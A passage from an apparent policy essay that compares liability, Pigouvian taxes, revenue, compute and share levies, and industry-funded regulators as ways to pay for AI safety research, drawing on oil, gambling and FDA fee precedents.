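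If a safety method cost $100 million and prevented $80 million of harm at each of five companies, no developer would fund it alone, even under full liability, although it would prevent $400 million of harm in total. Weil recognises that liability has this limit because much safety research is a public good, and suggests prizes, government subsidies and philanthropy to fill the gap.

Lawsuits occasionally fund prevention. During the Boulder hearing, Justice Elena Kagan compared the case with the states' lawsuits against tobacco companies in the 1990s. Those companies had to fund campaigns about the effects of smoking, according to Grist's *Supreme Court wrestles with who should pay for climate change* (2026). An AI developer could similarly agree to fund safety research as part of a settlement. The money would arrive only after serious harm and probably years in court, and the amount would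 depend on the strength of the victims' case rather than on what the research needed.

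## Levies on developers to pay for safety research

A levy brings in money every year, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Governments already charge oil companies to pay for clean-ups, bookmakers to pay for research, and drug makers to pay for safety reviews. A similar charge on AI developers could pay for safety research. The right rate depends on whether lawmakers want to discourage dangerous work or only to raise money.

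### A price on harm or a budget for research

A Pigouvian tax on an activity equals the harm the activity does to other people, so a company will give up the activity if it is worth less to the company than that harm. The tax works by changing what companies do, even if the government spends the revenue on something unrelated. With a funding levy, lawmakers decide how much money a programme needs and divide that amount among the companies, so the benefit comes from the spending.

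Suppose two developers each earn $50 billion a year. As in the liability example, each has a 0.1% chance of causing a $5 trillion accident, here in any one year, and lawsuits would leave $4.6 billion of the expected harm unpaid. A Pigouvian tax should charge each company that amount. The government also wants $1 billion a year for safety research. The two rates are:

Pigouvian tax: $4.6 billion / $50 billion = 9.2% of revenue

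Funding levy: $1 billion / $100 billion = 1% of revenue

If the chance of an accident were a hundred times smaller, the Pigouvian rate would fall to 0.092%, but the levy would stay at 1%. Experts' estimates of the risk differ by more than a factor of a hundred, so nobody can set the Pigouvian rate with confidence, whereas a research budget is much easier to agree on.

A flat tax on revenue is also a poor Pigouvian tax, even if the average rate is right. A developer that halved its risk should owe $2.3 billion less, but its tax wouldn't change. To reward safety, the tax would have to depend on each company's risk, which insurers and regulators don't yet have a way to measure.

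A Pigouvian tax is an unreliable way to fund research because its revenue falls as developers do less of what it taxes. The loss would be acceptable if developers had become safer, but not if they had switched to something equally dangerous that the tax didn't cover.

### A tax on training data

Joshua Sammet and William Wale proposed a Pigouvian tax on training large models in an entry for a policy hackathon. They wanted to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence without burdening small, specialised models, so they based the tax on a model's size as well as its data. For a model with P parameters trained on D bytes of data, the charge is:

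Φ(P, D) = max(P × D × γ − cap, 0)

Here γ is a price that the government sets for each type of data, and the cap is an allowance that exempts small models. A developer that trains an existing model further pays only for what it adds:

Tax = Φ(P, D after training) − Φ(P, D before training)

A company can't escape the tax by splitting one large training run into many small ones, because the tax calculation includes all the data from earlier training.

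To show how the formula works, Sammet and Wale set the allowance at zero and chose γ so that the levy on a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text would be $1 billion. That makes γ about 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁶ dollars per parameter per byte. At the same rate, the levy on a model that detects skin cancer, with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images, would be 73 cents.

Sammet and Wale put the $1 billion tax at about 200 times the cost of the training run. A tax that high would stop most developers from training such a model, so it might raise very little. Sammet and Wale list safety research as one possible use of the revenue, along with a basic income and transfers to poorer countries.

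The tax depends heavily on how the law defines training data. OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of web text and kept only about 570 gigabytes after filtering. Counting only the filtered text would cut the tax from $1 billion to about $13 million. Better training methods would also lower the tax. A developer that reached the same ability with half the parameters and half the data would pay a quarter as much for an equally dangerous model.

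One reader objected that the risk from AI models doesn't add up the way pollution from cars does. A thousand drivers do about a thousand times as much harm as one, but the first company to reach a new level of ability adds far more risk than a company that later trains a similar or weaker model. Under the formula, both companies would pay the same. The reader suggested taxing only models with at least, say, 30% as many parameters as the most advanced one, and charging more the further a model is above that threshold.

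This is a good criticism of a tax meant to slow the most advanced research, but later models can still be dangerous. A weaker model with poor safeguards may help criminals more than a stronger one with good safeguards, and competitors that are catching up pressure the leader to go faster. A moving threshold would also reduce a company's bill whenever a rival trained a larger model.

The same reader guessed that fewer than five companies had a realistic chance of building general AI first, and thought it would be simpler to require official permission for each dangerous training run. Requiring permission might well control risk better than a tax, but it would raise no money for research.

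### What to charge

A levy could be based on developers' revenue, profits, compute or shares. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) describes these and many other options, such as taxing data centres' electricity or robotaxis, and who would pay each tax.

A charge on profit would currently raise almost nothing. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are unprofitable. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), and Anthropic lost $567 million. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, but a 1% charge on that would have raised less than $10 million.

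Compute is easier to measure than training data, since cloud companies already meter it to bill their customers. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, which implies a total of nearly $19 billion. At that pace, a 1% charge would raise about $250 million a year from Anthropic. Unless the law covered only training, the charge would also apply to compute used to answer customers' questions.

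Several proposals would instead charge for use, for example by taxing tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Such charges would discourage everyday uses, most of which are harmless, and do little to slow the training of more dangerous models. A flat fee for each request could even encourage customers to switch to more powerful models, because they would pay less tax if they needed fewer requests.

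Revenue is probably the best basis for a funding levy. Companies already record it, and listed companies must publish audited accounts. The law would still need a common definition, because OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue differently, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). It would also have to specify how much of Google's or Meta's revenue counts, since both use AI to improve products such as search and advertising.

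A levy on shares could raise the most. A company would pay by issuing new shares to a public fund. It would spend no cash, but its existing shareholders would own a smaller part of it. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November (The Korea Times, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, 2026), and OpenAI's latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion. A single transfer of 1% of each company would be worth about $32.5 billion in total. Spending 5% of that each year would provide about $1.6 billion for research.

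That income would rise and fall with the share price. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above their offer price, later fell below it, and then recovered. The fund would also have a conflict of interest, because it would gain when the developers grew faster. Coefficient Giving avoids this conflict by giving away its own shares in AI companies.

### Lessons from oil, gambling and medicines

The American Superfund law of 1980 made polluters liable for toxic waste sites. It also taxed crude oil and 42 chemicals to pay for cleaning up sites where no polluter could pay. By the mid-1990s the oil tax was 9.7 cents a barrel. Congress let the taxes expire at the end of 1995, and by 2003 the fund had used up its reserves, which left general taxpayers to cover most of the cost.

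Congress brought the chemical taxes back in 2022, at up to $9.74 a ton, and an oil tax in 2023, at 16.4 cents a barrel. Its forecasters expected the taxes to raise about $26 billion over ten years. A refinery pays the same tax per barrel no matter how careful it is, so the oil tax does little to make any one refinery safer.

Britain's gambling levy is a closer model for AI because it pays for research. Until 2025, gambling companies chose how much to give to research, prevention and treatment, and some gave token sums. Some researchers refused the money because they didn't want to depend on the industry. Since April 2025 the law has required most online companies to pay 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings. Betting shops and casinos pay 0.5%, and several other kinds of business pay 0.1% or 0.2%.

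The British government expected its gambling levy to raise about £100 million a year. Half goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research, so researchers get roughly £20 million. The Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, collects the money, but UK Research and Innovation, the national science funder, awards the research grants. This keeps gambling companies from choosing which studies to support. The levy raises less if people gamble less, and an AI levy would have the same weakness if developers' business shrank.

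Drug makers have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new medicines since 1992, when reviews often took more than two years. In the 2026 fiscal year, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. Application fees and annual charges on approved drugs raise about $1.5 billion a year and cover most of the cost of the reviews, which are now much faster.

If AI developers paid a review fee as large as the FDA's for each new model, ten models a year would raise $47 million, nearly five times CAISI's current budget. The fee would pay for government testing, as the FDA's fees pay for drug reviews, but would not by itself fund research into new safety methods.

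### What 1% of revenue would raise

In August 2026, Reuters put Anthropic's annual revenue rate at just over $65 billion. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. At those rates, a 1% levy on both companies' revenue would have raised about $1.35 billion a year, though reported revenue figures for AI companies have changed quickly.

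OpenAI's figure now looks too high. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. The $50 billion combines active subscriptions with a projection of recent use, so it is not what OpenAI earned in the past year. It comes from unnamed sources, although the company's finance chief has given a similar figure for September.

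Anthropic's revenue is better documented. Its amended prospectus, summarised in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), lists revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter, or about $68 billion a year if multiplied by four. The table shows how much a 1% levy on the two companies would raise under different revenue figures.

| Figures used | OpenAI | Anthropic | 1% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
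| Press reports from August and September | $70 billion | $65 billion | $1.35 billion |
| OpenAI's November rate, Anthropic's third quarter times four | $50 billion | $68 billion | $1.18 billion |
| Both companies' third quarter times four | $40 billion | $68 billion | $1.08 billion |

The levy would therefore raise about $1.1 to $1.2 billion a year, which is about 60% of the donations expected for AI safety in 2026 and 12 to 13 times UK AISI's annual budget. Paying for Philip Fox's $3.6 billion alignment fund would require a levy of about 3%.

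All these figures project recent sales over a full year. Tax authorities usually tax money that a company has already earned, and Anthropic's revenue over the 12 months to September was only about $35 billion. A 1% levy would therefore raise about $350 million from Anthropic, not $680 million. The yield would catch up if sales kept growing, but those planning the research budget should not assume that they will, since OpenAI's November figure was nearly 20% below the company's own forecast for the quarter.

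Research might also get only part of the money. If an AI levy gave 20% to research, as the gambling levy does, research would get $236 million of the $1.18 billion. That is a large sum for university research, but less than Coefficient Giving committed to AI in August.

### Where recent proposals would send the money

Ramzanali cites an October 2026 poll in which 64% of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. But most of the recent proposals for such taxes would spend the revenue on people who lose work or income because of AI rather than on safety research.

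*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a proposal to create jobs if AI causes mass unemployment, by taxing AI tokens to pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. City AM's *OpenAI calls for 'tax on automated labour'* reports that OpenAI wants governments to rely less on payroll taxes and more on taxes on profits, capital gains and automated labour. The company also wants incentives for firms to retain and retrain workers.

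Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) describes Senator Sanders's proposal for a 50% tax, payable in new shares, on AI companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million a year. The government could also tax shares issued later to keep the public's stake at 50%. The proposal defines AI companies broadly enough to include Nvidia, Tesla and Dell. Sanders expects the shares to be worth $7 trillion. A fund would pay out 5% of their average value each year, or $350 billion, which is about $1,000 a year for each person in the United States, not $1,000 a month as the headline says.

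The law professors Sarah Polcz and Jeremy Bearer-Friend also argue in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (2026) that a tax is the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI. *Reason* objects that Sanders's bill would probably reduce the companies' value and therefore the payments. Even if the shares lost half their value, 1% of the annual payout would be $1.75 billion, almost as much as this year's expected donations to AI safety.

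Public ownership could affect safety without funding any research. Under Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and choose representatives for each company's board. They could press a company to delay a dangerous model, but they might hesitate because a delay could reduce the payments to the public.

Other proposed levies would support culture. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, has called for AI companies to pay one. Elysian Press' *The case for taxing AI slop* describes a very small levy on the largest producers that would help artists, local newspapers and 25,000 researchers and educators. None of the researchers and educators would work on generative AI, which would exclude most safety researchers.

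Few proposals mention safety research. Sammet and Wale include it among several options, and Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel would fund it from tax penalties on companies that break safety rules. Anthropic may also fund it voluntarily. Its prospectus sets aside 5% of its shares for a public benefit fund, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). The shares would be worth about $100 billion at the November valuation, but the fund is not yet committed to spending any of that on safety research.

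### A watchdog paid for by the industry

A law creating an industry-funded regulator could be easier to pass than a new tax. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokerage firms and charges them for its work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA and must approve its rules.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body to test advanced AI models, and wanted the industry to pay for the body's experts and compute. The Trump administration was considering its own version, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop and which would report to the SEC. Eastland and Cook reported that it was unclear how the government's version would be funded.

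AI companies were still working on a regulator in September. According to Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026), the regulator would require a law, partly to protect the companies from accusations of colluding against competitors. President Trump and several Republicans have said they don't want to constrain the industry, which makes such a law less likely.

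A watchdog with UK AISI's budget of about $88 million a year would cost only 0.07% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue. But Hassabis wants the money to pay for testing models, and a watchdog would not necessarily fund outside research on making them safer. Lawmakers could use the same fee to fund research grants too, as long as the companies did not award the grants themselves.

### Relocation, prices and small firms

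Developers might move abroad to escape a levy. Britain's gambling levy largely avoids this problem because it applies to any online company licensed to serve British customers, wherever its offices are. A levy on AI sales could work the same way, and few developers would give up American customers to avoid a 1% charge. A tax on training would be much easier to escape, because a company could train its model abroad and still sell it at home.

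Free models are harder to tax because downloads of open-weight models bring the developer no revenue. A high tax on paid models could push customers towards free ones, including Chinese models that face no similar tax. A 1% tax would raise prices too little to persuade many people to switch.

Developers would probably pass some of the cost on to customers. If OpenAI passed on all of a $500 million levy to its roughly 100 million paying subscribers, each would pay an extra $5 a year, or less if business customers paid part of it. A Pigouvian tax is partly meant to raise prices so that customers take the harm into account when they decide how much to use. Under a funding levy, AI users pay for safety research through higher prices, which seems fairer than charging taxpayers who don't use AI.

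A levy on revenue would matter more to some companies than to others. A 1% levy on third-quarter revenue would have increased OpenAI's operating loss by about 1% and Anthropic's by about 30%, because Anthropic was much closer to making a profit.

Small firms need an exemption, which would cost little. If the levy applied only to revenue above $200 million, OpenAI and Anthropic would together pay $4 million less a year. This design also avoids a sudden bill when a growing company crosses the threshold. The FDA gives small companies a similar exemption, waiving the fee for their first drug application. Start-ups that build products on larger companies' models would still pay indirectly if those companies raised their prices.

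Sammet and Wale's tax would be harder on newcomers, because companies that had already trained large models would owe nothing for them, while a new competitor would have to pay before it could catch up. A levy on current sales applies equally to old and new models.

### Keeping the money independent

A regulator that depends on an industry for money may become reluctant to upset it. Every five years, the FDA negotiates with drug companies over the fees they pay and the deadlines for reviewing their drugs. In 2008, Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data, but the finding is a reason to keep deadlines out of funding negotiations.

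*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues from the finance industry's experience that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Le360 quotes Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objecting to a small group of AI companies writing the rules for everyone. Cohere would have to follow rules that larger competitors had helped to write.

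Companies can't withdraw a compulsory levy, but a regulator that received a fixed 1% of revenue would still lose money whenever it delayed a popular model. Lawmakers could avoid this by fixing the regulator's budget and adjusting the rate. At current sales, a $1 billion budget would require a levy of 0.85%. If safety rules cut sales by a fifth, the rate would have to rise to 1.06% to raise the same amount.

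Earmarking a levy for safety research doesn't guarantee an increase in total funding, because lawmakers can cut what they were already spending. After the Superfund taxes returned, Congress reduced the clean-up programme's ordinary annual funding from about $1.3 billion to about $540 million for 2024. The drug-fee law protects against this by letting the FDA collect fees only if Congress keeps the agency's other funding above a minimum. An AI levy could include the same condition for CAISI and university research grants.

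Developers could also cut their own safety spending to offset the levy. At a 1% levy, Anthropic would pay about $680 million a year, more than the rough estimate of $540 million for its safety compute. Lawmakers could let companies subtract their spending on safety research from the bill, but that would bring back the incentive to relabel ordinary work as safety research. A simpler rule would charge every company the full levy and require it to publish its safety spending, so any cuts would be visible.
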